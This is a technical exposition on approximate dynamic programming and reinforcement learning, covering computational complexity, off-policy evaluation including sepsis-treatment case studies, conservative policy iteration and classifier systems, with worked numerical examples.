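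When the action is an amount, such as how much to spend, the loss can shrink faster than the error. If the value falls with the square of the distance from the best amount, and the errors for two amounts differ at most in proportion to the distance between them, then halving the errors cuts the upper bound on the loss to a quarter. The bound is looser in states where the value is nearly flat around the best amount, because a small error can move the chosen amount a long way.

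These losses come from a single step. If the policy can lose 2δ at every step, the total loss can reach 2δ/(1−β), or 20δ when β is 0.9. Here δ is the largest error in any state, and it can be large even when the visit-weighted error is small. In the delivery example, the square root of the value error is only 0.29, but the estimate for heavy loads is off by 2.72. Rust gives the same warning about fitting values by least squares.

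Rawat reports a limit on the value error for programs that repeat the Bellman calculation with an approximator. It has three parts:

- the effect of the starting guess, which shrinks by a factor of β with each repetition
- the error caused by the approximator's limited flexibility, multiplied by 1/(1−β)², which is 100 when β is 0.9
- the error from limited data, which shrinks with the square root of the number of observations

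More data reduce only the last part. Rawat's simulations show that the error from the approximator can persist. In a model of economic growth, a set of functions that could represent the state values almost perfectly reduced the error to 0.001. The same functions could not represent action values well, and when a program used them for that purpose, the error stayed at 1.65 no matter how many times the program repeated the calculation.

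A further coefficient multiplies all three parts and measures how much more common states can become than they were in the data. It equals 1 if the data come from the optimal policy, and it rises when states that were rare in the data become common later. For the delivery company, using the shortcut for heavy loads costs an average of 0.02 per delivery when heavy loads make up 1 per cent of deliveries. If their share rises to 20 per cent, the average cost rises to 0.4, and the program will continue to choose the shortcut until someone refits the line.

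## When the full decision problem cannot be solved

Correcting good-state bias exactly requires the value function. In many real problems nobody can compute it, even if the rewards and transition probabilities are known exactly. A problem is intractable if the computation it requires grows too fast with its size for anyone to carry out. Rust (1996), in *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, distinguishes intractable problems, which some method would eventually solve, from unsolvable problems, which no method can solve.

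Intractability is also different from a lack of data. The bus company with three worn engines could solve its decision problem on a pocket calculator if it knew how likely a breakdown was, but it doesn't, and a faster computer would not help. In Go, the rules specify every move exactly, but there are far too many positions to evaluate, and records of more games would not reduce their number.

### States multiply with the variables

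Backward induction over T months takes about T × A × S² arithmetic steps, where A is the number of actions and S is the number of states. S is squared because the calculation for each state averages over every state that might come next. A savings problem with 1,000 states and ten actions takes about ten million steps per month, which an ordinary computer finishes in a fraction of a second.

Finite decision problems belong to the class P, meaning that a computer can solve them in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of their size. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that they are among the hardest problems in P. Dividing the work among many processors therefore probably can't make solving them dramatically faster, unless every action has only one possible outcome.

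A power of the number of states can still be enormous, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality. If a company tracks 20 variables with ten levels each, it has 10^20 states, and storing one value for each would take about 800 million terabytes. If any state can follow any other, a single sweep of value iteration for a single action covers 10^40 pairs of states. A machine that handled 10^18 pairs a second would need more than 300 trillion years.

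Whether a problem counts as easy therefore depends on how one measures its size. Twenty short formulas, each describing how one variable changes, may fit on a page and still define 10^20 states. According to *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, when the description is very compact, provably no algorithm can always compute the optimal policy in time polynomial in the description's length.

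### Hidden states

The problem gets harder when the decision-maker can't see the state. Suppose the bus company can't inspect its engines and only learns each month whether an engine is noisy. The best action may depend on the engine's whole history of monthly reports, and after 30 months there are more than a billion possible histories.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the version with hidden states is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. Most computer scientists believe that such problems need more than polynomial time, though nobody has proved it.

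The company could replace the history with its current estimate of the probability of each level of wear. This estimate contains everything in the history that matters for the decision, so it can serve as the state. But with 20 levels of wear, it consists of 19 numbers that can each take any value between 0 and 1, so the problem becomes continuous in 19 dimensions.

Settling for a simple policy helps only partly. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* considers policies that have a short description and run for a limited number of steps. Finding the best such policy is complete for the class NP^PP, which lies within PSPACE but still contains many routing and scheduling problems with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

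Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that, for problems with hidden states and no last step, it is undecidable whether some policy reaches a given level of reward, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* reports this result for all the main ways of adding up rewards. Roughly, the search has no natural end because a longer plan might always do better than those already checked.

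With discounting, this applies only to exact answers. If β is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the rewards after the hundredth step add less than 0.0003 to the value. Checking every plan for the first 100 steps would get that close, but there are usually far too many plans to check.

### Continuous states

Wealth, prices and temperatures can take any value in a range, so a computer can only approximate the value function. Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, worked out how much effort this takes in the worst case. They considered problems with n state variables and m action variables, each between 0 and 1. Costs and transition probabilities change smoothly, in the sense that a small change in the state or action changes them at most in proportion. An algorithm can look up the exact cost and transition probabilities at any point, so data are not the difficulty.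 It has to return values within ε of the true ones in every state. The number of look-ups it needs grows in proportion to

(1 / ((1 − β)² ε))^(2n+m)

The exponent is 2n + m because looking up a transition probability requires a present state, a next state and an action. The table shows the effect of halving the error when there is one action variable.

| State variables | Exponent | Halving the error multiplies the look-ups by |
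|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 32 |
| 5 | 11 | 2,048 |
| 10 | 21 | about 2 million |
| 20 | 41 | about 2 trillion |

The proof compares two problems that an algorithm can't tell apart. In the first, every next state is equally likely whatever action is taken. The proof divides all combinations of present state, next state and action into small cubes. An algorithm that makes too few look-ups misses many of these cubes. The proof then constructs a second problem that matches the first at every point the algorithm looked up, but in which some actions make low-cost states slightly more likely inside the missed cubes. The algorithm returns the same values for both problems, so if the true values differ by more than 2ε, it must be wrong by more than ε in at least one of them. Smoothness limits how much can change inside a small cube, so the algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε only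 if it checks enough very small cubes.

The discount factor matters so much because a small overlooked chance can add up over many periods. Suppose a firm pays a cost of 1 every period, and some action would give it a 0.001 chance per period of ending this cost permanently. Taking that action lowers the total expected cost only from 10 to 9.9 when β = 0.9, but from 100 to 91 when β = 0.99. A more patient firm therefore has to know the transition probabilities much more precisely.

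Accepting large errors in a few states would not avoid the curse of dimensionality. Chow and Tsitsiklis showed that the number of look-ups grows at the same rate when the error is averaged over all states. They also claimed that finding a nearly optimal policy is as hard as finding the values. In an erratum, Chow and Tsitsiklis (2007) withdrew their short argument for this claim but maintained that it is probably true. The missing proof matters because a decision-maker needs good actions more than accurate values, and knowing a good policy doesn't by itself give its value.

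These are also worst-case results for algorithms that don't use random numbers. A particular problem may have a structure that makes it much easier.

### Large problems that can be solved

Evans and McGough's proof covers linear-quadratic problems, in which the value function is quadratic. With 20 variables, the function has only 231 coefficients, which a computer can find in polynomial time by solving a matrix equation called the Riccati equation. A choice between keeping and replacing an engine doesn't fit this structure.

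Rust's 1996 paper covers a different class, with continuous states but a finite list of actions, such as keeping or replacing the engine. His algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw N states at random and guess a value for each.
2. For each of these states and each action, estimate the expected future value by averaging the values of the N states, giving more weight to those that are more likely to come next.
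3. Add the immediate reward, take the best action's total as the state's new value, and repeat until the values settle.
4. For any other state, do the same calculation once with the final values.

When there are only a few actions, most of the computation is averaging over possible next states, and random samples can do this without a grid that grows exponentially. The last step also avoids interpolating between the sampled states, which would bring back the exponential growth. Rust proved that the computation grows at most in proportion to d⁴ / ((1 − β)⁸ ε⁴), where d is the number of state variables. Doubling the number of variables multiplies this bound by 16. This polynomial bound can still be very large, since the term in β alone contributes a factor of 100 million when β is 0.9.

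Random sampling doesn't help in the same way when actions are continuous. Choosing the best action can then mean finding the highest point of an irregular function of many variables, a problem that is itself subject to the curse of dimensionality.

Bray (2022) showed in *A Comment on "Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality"* that Rust's result covers far fewer problems than it seems to. Suppose each of a company's variables almost always stays in the same half of its range from one month to the next. With 20 variables, next month's state almost always lies in a region that takes up about a millionth of the space. A random sample of a million states contains about one from that region, which is too few to average. With 40 variables, it takes about a trillion states to get one.

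Rust's bound requires this kind of concentration to grow no faster than a power of d. Each variable that stays in its half doubles the concentration, so very few can do so. If the concentration can be at most d, for example, only ten of 1,024 variables can stay in their halves, because 2^10 is 1,024. Bray proved that, in general, only about log(d) of the d variables can depend meaningfully on the past. The rest have to behave almost like fresh random draws each period. His 2021 appendix, *Rust's Algorithm Under a General Sampling Density*, shows that drawing the sample from a different distribution doesn't remove the limit.

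This restriction is serious because wealth, health and engine wear all depend heavily on their previous values. However, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the general applicability of such methods as disputed.

Bray also proved that the algorithm works under simpler conditions if one accepts bad estimates in a tiny part of the state space. He sees no practical difference between good estimates for all states and for 99.9999 per cent of them. But that percentage is a share of the space's volume, and a company may spend all its time in the remaining part. If a company's 20 variables all stay in the upper half of their ranges, for example, it uses less than 0.0001 per cent of the space, and all the estimates there could be bad.

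Kearns, Mansour and Ng proposed sparse sampling, which plans only from the decision-maker's current state instead of computing values for the whole state space. For each action, it draws a few possible next states from a simulator, then does the same from each of those, continuing to a chosen depth. It then works backwards, averaging over the samples and taking the best action at each point. The number of draws doesn't depend on the number of states, but it grows exponentially with the depth. With two actions and ten samples for each, looking three steps ahead takes 8,420 draws, and looking ten steps ahead takes about 10 trillion. With β = 0.9, rewards after the first 22 steps still carry about 10 per cent of the total weight, and looking that far takes more than 10^28 draws. The decision-maker also has to repeat the calculation at every new state.

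Later work gives stronger guarantees for problems with finitely many actions. *Nonlinear Monte Carlo methods with polynomial runtime for Bellman equations* (2023) introduces sampling methods that avoid the curse of dimensionality under weak conditions and, like sparse sampling, need only a simulator. *Deep neural networks can provably solve Bellman equations for Markov decision processes* (2025) proves that neural networks can approximate the values without their size growing exponentially with the number of variables, provided that networks of moderate size can approximate the rewards and transitions.

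The existence of such a network doesn't guarantee that training will find it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that one can turn the Bellman equation into a regression problem, in which a computer adjusts a network's parameters until the equation's two sides nearly agree. But this is an irregular optimisation problem with many variables. Randomness can help a program escape a poor solution, but it doesn't remove the curse of dimensionality from such problems in general.

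Rawat describes three kinds of structure that recent theory can exploit. The value function may be smooth enough for a neural network to represent it efficiently. Each variable may depend on only a few others, as when a machine's wear depends on its own age and one neighbouring machine. Or the errors in the Bellman equation may have low rank, which means a short list of numbers can describe them. In each case, the amount of computation depends on the structure instead of the number of variables, but there is also a large constant and a condition that someone has to check.

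### Nine thousand small problems

People often make a problem manageable by splitting it up. Rust describes a steel company that buys about 9,000 products wholesale and sells them from its warehouse. The company must track the stock and wholesale price of each product, so the full problem has about 18,000 dimensions. In a study with George Hall, Rust treated each product as a separate firm with its own problem.

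With ten levels of stock and ten of price, each product has 100 states, so solving for each of the 9,000 products separately involves 900,000 states in total. Solving for them jointly would involve 10^18,000 states.

The solution for each product is a rule with two stock levels: when stock falls below the lower level, the company orders enough to reach the upper one. Both levels are lower when the wholesale price is high, so the company stocks up when steel is cheap. In simulations for 1997 to 2004, using prices that had actually been available to the company, profits on several products were 12 to 29 per cent higher than what it earned.

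Splitting the problem by product gives an exact solution only if profits add up across products and no decision about one product affects what the company can do with another. Rust says this requires that the warehouse never run out of space and that a shortage of money never limit what the company buys. If the warehouse holds 100 tonnes and the separate solutions are to buy 60 tonnes each of two products, the company can't carry out both, and it can't tell from either solution which purchase to cut.

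Rust judged that both conditions held well enough for this company. For another company they might hold almost all the time but fail when buying is most profitable. If the prices of many products fall together, a company following the separate rules will try to stock up on all of them at once and may run out of warehouse space.

### A simplified problem or a realistic one

Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for accepting a good enough decision when nobody can find the best one. He described two ways to do this. A decision maker can find the optimal solution to a simplified problem, as Rust did for the steel company, or a satisfactory solution to a more realistic problem, as an experienced buyer does with a heuristic that accounts for storage and cash. Simon thought neither approach was better in general.

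Suppose the optimal policy for a model without storage limits has a predicted profit of 120. With the limits included, that policy might earn 100, while the buyer's heuristic earns 105. A buyer who compared the predicted 120 with the heuristic's 105 would choose the wrong policy, because the two figures come from different problems. To compare the policies fairly, the buyer can test both in the most realistic simulation available.

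Rust favours solving simplified problems, but mostly for narrow, well-defined decisions. Satellite navigation is an example, since it computes a fast route but not whether the trip is worthwhile. In the business applications he describes, the solution is only a recommendation, which a manager can overrule. He doubts that firms would let dynamic programming run the whole business.

### Judging a policy without knowing the best one

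Without the optimum, nobody can tell how far a given policy falls short of it. The policy's own value is much easier to estimate, because one can simulate the policy many times and average the results. Adding variables makes this harder only if each run takes longer or the results vary more. Calculating the value exactly can be much harder. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that, with hidden states, calculating the expected reward of even one given small policy is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Simulation avoids this difficulty by approximating the value, though it needs many runs when large losses are rare.

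One can then compare policies with each other. Rust and Sungjin Cho found that a Korean car rental company replaced its cars too early, after about 2.7 years. They solved a dynamic programme and calculated that keeping the cars roughly twice as long, and renting out the older ones at a discount, would raise profits by 18 to 140 per cent, depending on the model of car. The company tested a version of this policy at four rural locations, where it delayed replacements and cut the rental price of cars more than two years old by 20 per cent. Average rental revenue was 12 per cent higher there than at six other locations that kept the old policy.

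Ten locations are a small sample, but the result is evidence that the new policy was better than the old one. It doesn't show how close the new policy was to optimal. A policy can beat every rival tried against it and still be far from optimal, as KataGo's record before the ring attack shows.

An upper bound on what any policy could earn limits the possible shortfall. One way to get such a bound is to make the problem easier, for instance by letting the decision-maker know the future. If the household with a monthly income of 1 or 3 and cash of 1 to 4 knew all its future incomes, it would save 1 only when a high month (income 3) came just before a low month (income 1). It would earn 8 in a high month before another high month, 6 in a high month before a low one, 6 in a low month after a high one, and 0 in a low month after another low one. These four cases are equally common, so the average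 is 5 a month.

No policy without this foresight can have a higher long-run average. The saving policy also averages 5, so it is optimal by this measure, and we can show this without solving the Bellman equation. The spending policy averages 4, which is 1 less than optimal.

Bounds that assume knowledge of the future are often much less informative. Suppose a game pays 10 for correctly guessing the toss of a fair coin. A player who knew the future would average 10, but every real policy averages 5. The bound therefore allows a shortfall of up to 5, even though every real policy is optimal.

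## Partial corrections that do not need the full solution

Several methods can reveal mistakes in a policy without computing the best one. Some need new trials and others use an existing log, and each misses different kinds of mistakes.

### Testing one change at a time

In one-step policy improvement, also called rollout, the learner keeps its current policy and works out what a single departure from it would be worth. This takes a simulator, or some other way to run the policy repeatedly from the same state:

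1. In the present state, try one of the available actions.
2. Follow the current policy from then on and add up the discounted rewards.
3. Repeat this many times for each action and average the totals.
4. Take the action with the highest average.

In the two-state example, a learner stuck with rule 1 in good periods has a policy worth 44 from a good period. Using rule 2 once and then returning to that policy is worth 46, so the learner switches to rule 2 in good periods, and this single change gives it the best policy. The 46 is well below 55, the value of rule 2 when the learner keeps using it, but the learner only needs to know which rule is better in that state.

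If the averages are exact, Howard's proof guarantees that the new policy is at least as good as the old one in every state. As *A Fast and Reliable Policy Improvement Algorithm* (2016) points out, the learner needs these averages only in the states it visits, so the other states add no work, however many there are.

The averages are never exact, though. In the example, luck in later periods typically moves each total by about 8, while the difference between the rules is only 2. If the learner tries each rule once, it picks the wrong one more than four times in ten. Reducing this to one time in 20 takes about 90 trials of each rule. A simulator needs far fewer trials because it can replay the same sequence of good and bad periods for both rules. Luck then affects both totals equally, so a single pair of trials shows the difference of 2.

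Some learners replace the trials with estimated values for the next states. According to a bound quoted in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002), if the estimates are wrong by at most ε, the new policy can be worse than the old one by up to 2βε/(1−β), which is 18ε when β is 0.9. The errors matter only if the actions lead to different next states. When the household has cash of 3, saving leads to 2 or 4 and spending leads to 1 or 3. Saving is better by 1.6 under the best policy, so errors of 0.9 in the four values could be enough to make the household switch to spending.

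Rollout can also miss an improvement that requires two changes. Suppose a bus company can overhaul an engine in two monthly stages that cost 5 each, and a finished overhaul is worth 20. The company's policy is never to start an overhaul and to abandon any that is half finished. Starting one and then returning to this policy costs 5 and earns nothing, so rollout rejects it, even though the whole overhaul is worth −5 + 0.9 × 15 = 8.5. The current policy never leaves an engine half overhauled, but if the company also tested a change in that state, it would find that finishing is worth 15, and starting would look worthwhile in the next round.

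### Reweighting a log

A hospital can't try out every treatment policy on its patients. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), a survey, therefore considers off-policy evaluation critical in medicine. Off-policy evaluation estimates how one policy would perform from data that another policy produced. The standard approach is importance weighting, which counts a logged history more heavily if the new policy would have been more likely to produce it:

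weight of a history = product over its steps of [chance of the logged action under the new policy / its chance under the old policy]

estimate = average over histories of [weight × discounted total reward]

Given the state and action, the probability of each next state is the same under both policies, so it doesn't appear in the formula and the evaluator doesn't need to know it.

Suppose the learner in the two-state example uses rule 1 in 80 per cent of good periods and rule 2 in the other 20 per cent. The new policy always uses rule 2. Here is a log of 20 periods:

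| State and rule | Entries | Reward | Chance under old policy | Chance under new policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, rule 1 | 8 | 8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Good, rule 2 | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| Bad, rule 2 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The plain average reward is 4.2. The weighted average is 2 × 5 × 10 divided by 20, which gives 5, the correct figure for the new policy. We can treat each period as a separate history here because the choice of rule doesn't affect the next period.

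The estimate is exact only because rule 2 appears in two of the ten good periods, which is its expected share. If it appeared once, the estimate would be 2.5, and if it appeared four times, the estimate would be 10. Such errors average out in a longer log of single periods. But when choices affect later states, the evaluator has to weight whole histories, and the weights multiply at every step. The next table shows the effect with the same probabilities.

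| Periods in a history | Share of histories with a weight above zero | Variance of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 2 |
| 5 | 8% | 242 |
| 10 | 0.6% | about 59,000 |
| 20 | 0.004% | about 3.5 billion |

The true average weight is always 1. Estimating even this average to within about 0.1 takes about 6 million histories of ten periods. Kakade and Langford give a more extreme example, a chain of 50 states with a goal at one end, where two of the three actions lead away from the goal. A learner that acts at random needs more than 10^15 steps on average to reach the goal. If it chose the right action 50 times in a row, that history would have a weight of 3^50, or about 7 × 10^23.

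The doubly robust estimator reduces the variance by starting from a model's predictions and using the log only to correct them. The evaluator works backwards through each history:

D(t) = V(s) + w × [u + β D(t+1) − Q(s,a)]

Here s, a and u are the state, action and reward at step t, and w is the weight for that step alone. V(s) is the model's value for the state under the new policy, and Q(s,a) is its value for the logged action. D is 0 after the last step, and the estimate is the average over all histories of D at the first step. If the model is perfect, the correction averages to zero. If the model is wrong but the weights are correct, the correction removes the model's error on average. The estimator is called doubly robust because it needs only the model or the weights to be correct, not both.

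Suppose that, in the log of 20 periods, a model predicts that rule 2 earns 9 in good periods, instead of the true 10, and 0 in bad ones.

| Good periods with rule 2 | Importance weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 4.75 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 5.5 |

When a learner always uses rule 1 in good periods, the doubly robust estimate for those periods is just the model's prediction. Importance weighting gives them a weight of 0 because the new policy would never use rule 1. That leaves only the bad periods, where the reward is 0, so the importance-weighted estimate is 0 however long the log is. The log has no rewards for rule 2 in good periods, so only a trial or outside knowledge can show what it earns there.

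### The sepsis evaluations

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can make organs fail. Researchers have learned policies for treating it from intensive care units' detailed records of patients' conditions and treatments. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) examines how to judge such policies from the records alone. It explains that importance weighting amounts to selecting the patients whose treatment matched the new policy's recommendations, and concludes that all the estimators it considers are unreliable for sepsis.

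If the new policy recommends a single treatment in each state, a patient's whole history gets a weight of 0 if the doctor chooses a different treatment even once. If doctors choose the recommended treatment 80 per cent of the time at each of 20 decisions, only about 12 in 1,000 histories match the policy at every decision. If they choose it half the time, about one in a million do.

Which histories match a policy can matter even more than how many do. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) considers a policy that never treats critically ill patients. Suppose 80 of 100 patients are mildly ill, go untreated and survive. The other 20 are critically ill and get treatment, and half of them die. If a death counts as −1 and survival as 0, the doctors' average is −0.1. A policy of never treating anyone matches only the 80 mild cases,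 so its estimate is 0, the best possible score.

This is another case of good-state bias, since the estimate comes only from patients who were likely to do well anyway. The 2021 paper avoids statistical off-policy evaluation because of problems like this, and because earlier research had found that even the best methods may fail to tell obviously good policies from obviously bad ones.

The same kind of data can also make a useful treatment look harmful. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a learned policy that recommended less aggressive treatment for patients with severe sepsis. One possible reason is that doctors treat the patients closest to death most aggressively, so if the recorded state doesn't fully capture how ill those patients are, aggressive treatment will have worse average outcomes.

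Doctors also don't record the probability of choosing each treatment, so an evaluator has to estimate the denominator of every weight. According to the 2019 survey, the results depend critically on this estimate. If the true chance of a treatment is 0.2 and the evaluator estimates 0.1, the weight doubles, and the same mistake at ten steps in a row makes the combined weight 1,024 times too large.

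A simulator lets researchers repeat an evaluation. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) used a sepsis simulator, with a well-trained policy standing in for current practice and a briefly trained one for a risky new candidate. Each of three estimators ran five times from different random starts. When the evaluation assumed that patients' responses would stay the same, the median estimate from fitted action values was 0.546, with a spread of 0.003 between runs. The weights alone gave 0.386, with a spread of 0.087. An estimator that combined the two gave 0.532, with a spread of 0.008. That spread is about a tenth of the spread from the weights alone, but it doesn't prove that the combined estimate is accurate, because a wrong model can give nearly the same wrong answer every time.

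### Choosing where trials start

If the log lacks a state, the learner can try to start new trials there. The bus company could leave a few engines half overhauled and see what happens if it finishes them. It could also test a later replacement schedule on buses that already have old engines, instead of waiting years for new ones to wear out.

Kakade and Langford analysed this idea for a learner that can start trials from any mix of states it chooses, called a restart distribution. They note that this ability is much weaker than knowing all the transition probabilities. Most people have far less control than this, since a household cannot go back to last year's savings.

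They showed why the choice of starting states matters with a result called the performance difference lemma. The advantage of an action is how much better it is to take that action once and then return to the current policy than to follow the current policy throughout. The lemma then says:

gain from switching = 1/(1−β) × average advantage of the new policy's actions, over the states that the new policy visits

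In the two-state example, rule 2 has an advantage of 2 in good periods (46 − 44), and the new policy changes nothing in bad ones. The average advantage is therefore 1. Multiplying it by 10 gives 10, which is the increase in average value from 40 to 50.

If the small household currently spends everything, saving has an advantage of 1.15 with cash of 3 and 2.15 with cash of 4. The saving policy spends a quarter of its time in each of the four states, so the average advantage is 0.825 and the gain is 8.25. A household that spends everything never has cash of 4, where saving helps most, so averaging over its own months would give an advantage of 0.575, all of it from cash of 3.

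This mismatch can stop a learner from improving. Policy gradient methods adjust a policy in small steps that raise its average performance. Kakade and Langford describe a two-state problem in which such a learner at first spends 20 per cent of its time in the second state. Staying in the first state earns reward, so the learner does it more often. It then visits the second state less and learns even less about what to do there. At one point the second state's share of its time falls to one in ten million, and the average reward hardly improves for a very long time.

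Their own method, conservative policy iteration, uses the restart distribution as follows:

1. Run the current policy from the chosen starting states and estimate the advantages of different actions in the states it reaches.
2. Form a candidate policy that mostly takes actions with large advantages.
3. Estimate the candidate's average advantage with new trials, and stop if it is too small.
4. Otherwise, follow the candidate in a small share of decisions and the current policy in the rest, and go back to step 1.

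The last step is cautious because the candidate may choose badly in some states, and following it all the time could lead to those states more often. *Safe Policy Iteration* explains the same idea in terms of values: one policy's action values are a good guide to another's performance if the two visit similar states. With α for the candidate's share of decisions, A for its average advantage and M for the largest size of its advantage or disadvantage in any state, Kakade and Langford proved that

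gain ≥ α/(1−β) × [A − 2αβM / (1 − β(1−α))]

In the two-state example, A is 1 and M is 2. If the learner switches completely to the candidate, the formula allows a loss of up to 26, although the switch gains 10. If the learner uses the candidate in one decision out of 50, the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.08, and the actual gain is 0.2. The guarantee is weak because it covers every problem with the same A and M, including those where the candidate leads to much worse states.

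The number of rounds before the method stops has a limit that doesn't depend on the number of states. How good the final policy is depends strongly on the starting states. If no candidate has an average advantage of ε or more, the remaining shortfall is at most

ε/(1−β)² × highest value over states of [best policy's share of time in s / share of trials that start in s]

Suppose the best policy spends 20 per cent of its time in a state where only 0.1 per cent of trials start. The ratio of these two figures is 200, so the loss could be large even when the average advantage is very small. If 10 per cent of trials start there instead, the ratio is 2.

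*Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis*, Langford's list of such results, says the guarantee requires knowing where the best policy spends its time, which nobody knows in advance. Kakade and Langford suggest using whatever is already known about this, or starting trials evenly across the states. *Exploring Restart Distributions* (2018) mentions researchers who started from states in experts' demonstrations, and proposes restarting from states in the learner's own best episodes instead. KataGo's developers similarly started some training games from ring-attack positions, but attackers then found other ring attacks.

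Starting trials evenly across all states has its own drawback when the policy has to be simple, because a simple policy that does well on average across all states may do badly in the ones that matter in use. Kakade and Langford therefore propose starting some of the trials from the states where the policy will begin in use.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves that ordinary gradient methods cannot avoid the dependence on this ratio, even with exact gradients. The natural policy gradient, a variant, avoids it if the gradient is exact and the policy has a separate number for every action in every state. It then comes within ε of the best value in at most 2/((1−β)²ε) steps, regardless of the number of states. When β is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, that is 2,000 steps. With an approximator, the dependence returns, and the ratio multiplies the part of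 the error that more data cannot remove.

Most programs in use rely on such approximators. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), the guarantees for mainstream methods still apply only when each state has its own value, or nearly so. The paper proposes versions of policy iteration meant to restore the guarantees for any approximator.

### Marking down what the log covers poorly

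When no new trials are possible, the learner has to decide from the log alone. It can counteract maximisation bias by using pessimistic estimates, which subtract a margin from each action's estimated value. The margin is larger when the log has fewer records of that action in that state.

Take the bus company that has seen three worn engines and no breakdowns. Replacing an engine is worth 92, while keeping it is worth 100 if it lasts the month and 46 if it breaks down, so the company's estimate for keeping is 100. One common margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which Kakade and Langford also use to decide how many trials they need:

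margin = range of possible outcomes × √(ln 20 / 2n)

This gives a figure that exceeds the true average at most one time in 20. With a range of 54 and n = 3, the margin is 38. The pessimistic value of keeping the engine is therefore 62, so the company replaces it, which is correct if one such engine in four breaks down.

In a sequential problem, the learner subtracts the margins inside the Bellman equation. A poorly recorded state then gets a low value, and so do actions that lead to it.

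Suppose every estimate is within its margin of the true value. The chosen policy is then worth at least its pessimistic value, which is at least as high as any rival's pessimistic value. A rival's pessimistic value is at most two margins below its true value, so the chosen policy is worse than the rival by at most twice the rival's margin, however little data the log has on the chosen policy. If the log covers a good policy well, the learner will therefore do nearly as well as that policy.

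If the log doesn't cover a good policy, pessimism can make the learner stick with a bad one. Suppose only one worn engine in 20 breaks down, so that keeping a worn engine is worth 97.3. Even if breakdowns occurred in exactly 5 per cent of the recorded cases, the company would need about 156 cases before the pessimistic value of keeping exceeded 92. If it replaces every worn engine in the meantime, it will never record those cases. This resembles the hot stove effect, except that it can start without a bad experience.

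In the two-state example, a learner that has used only rule 1 in good periods has no record of how rule 2 performs in them. A pessimistic estimate gives rule 2 the lowest value it could have, so the learner stays with rule 1. Correcting good-state bias here requires trying rule 2, which pessimism discourages, so the method is more useful for avoiding new mistakes than for finding old ones.

### Rating rules by accuracy

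Researchers working on classifier systems instead changed the score itself. They had found that general rules could also benefit from good-state bias. Suppose good and bad periods are equally common. A general rule applies in both and earns 10 in good periods and 1 in bad ones, while a specific rule applies only in bad periods and earns 3. The choice of rule doesn't affect the next period, so we can leave out future rewards, which add the same amount to both rules' strengths.

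The general rule averages 5.5 and the specific one 3, so the learner uses the general rule in bad periods too, and each time earns 2 less than it would with the specific rule. If the specific rule ranked first, the learner would use the general rule only in good periods. The general rule's average would then rise to 10, and it would immediately overtake the specific rule.

Kovacs (2004), in *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems*, calls such a rule a strong overgeneral. It applies in states where its action is wrong, but is stronger there than the correct rule. These rules depend on some states having higher rewards or values than others. Kovacs notes that all but trivial sequential problems have this property to a high degree, and calls strong overgenerals the Achilles' heel of systems that rate rules by strength.

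The problem gets worse because classifier systems also copy their strongest rules, recombine the parts into new ones, and delete weak rules to make room. Drugowitsch (2008), in *Design and Analysis of Learning Classifier Systems*, explains that the system then loses its information about states with low rewards. In the example, the system may delete the specific rule because that rule earns only 3, even though 3 is the best available in bad periods. Rules that act many steps before a reward are also at risk, since discounting keeps their strengths low.

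Stewart Wilson's XCS keeps a prediction of each rule's payoff but breeds rules according to how accurate those predictions are. The payoff is the reward plus the discounted highest prediction in the next state, as in Q-learning. Bull, in *Learning Classifier Systems*, describes the update for each rule that proposed the chosen action:

1. Move the rule's recorded error towards the difference between the payoff and the rule's prediction.
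2. Move the prediction towards the payoff.
3. Set the accuracy to 1 if the error is below a tolerance. Otherwise, set it to c × (tolerance / error)^k, where c and k are fixed numbers.
4. Divide the accuracy by the total for all rules that proposed the action.
5. Move the rule's fitness towards the result.

To choose an action, XCS averages the predictions of the rules that propose it, giving more weight to fitter rules. Suppose the tolerance is 0.5, c is 0.1 and k is 2. The general rule predicts 5.5 and is always wrong by 4.5, so its accuracy is about 0.001. The specific rule always earns the 3 it predicts, so its accuracy is 1.

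This alone doesn't correct the choice. If the general rule is the only one that proposes its action in bad periods, the prediction for that action is still 5.5. XCS also needs a rule that proposes the same action only in bad periods and correctly predicts a payoff of 1. The average prediction then falls to about 1, and XCS chooses the action that earns 3. A system that bred rules by strength would probably delete a rule that predicts 1, but XCS keeps it because it is accurate. Bull explains that XCS is meant to build a complete and accurate map of the payoffs, including the low ones.

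Accurate general rules still have an advantage in XCS, because a rule that applies in more states gets more chances to reproduce. But states with different values need different rules, even if the same action is best in all of them. In the original two-state example, always using rule 2 is the best policy, but its payoff is 55 in good periods and 45 in bad ones, so XCS would tend to split it into two rules. When nearly every state has a different value, XCS approaches one rule for each state and action, and much of the saving from general rules disappears.

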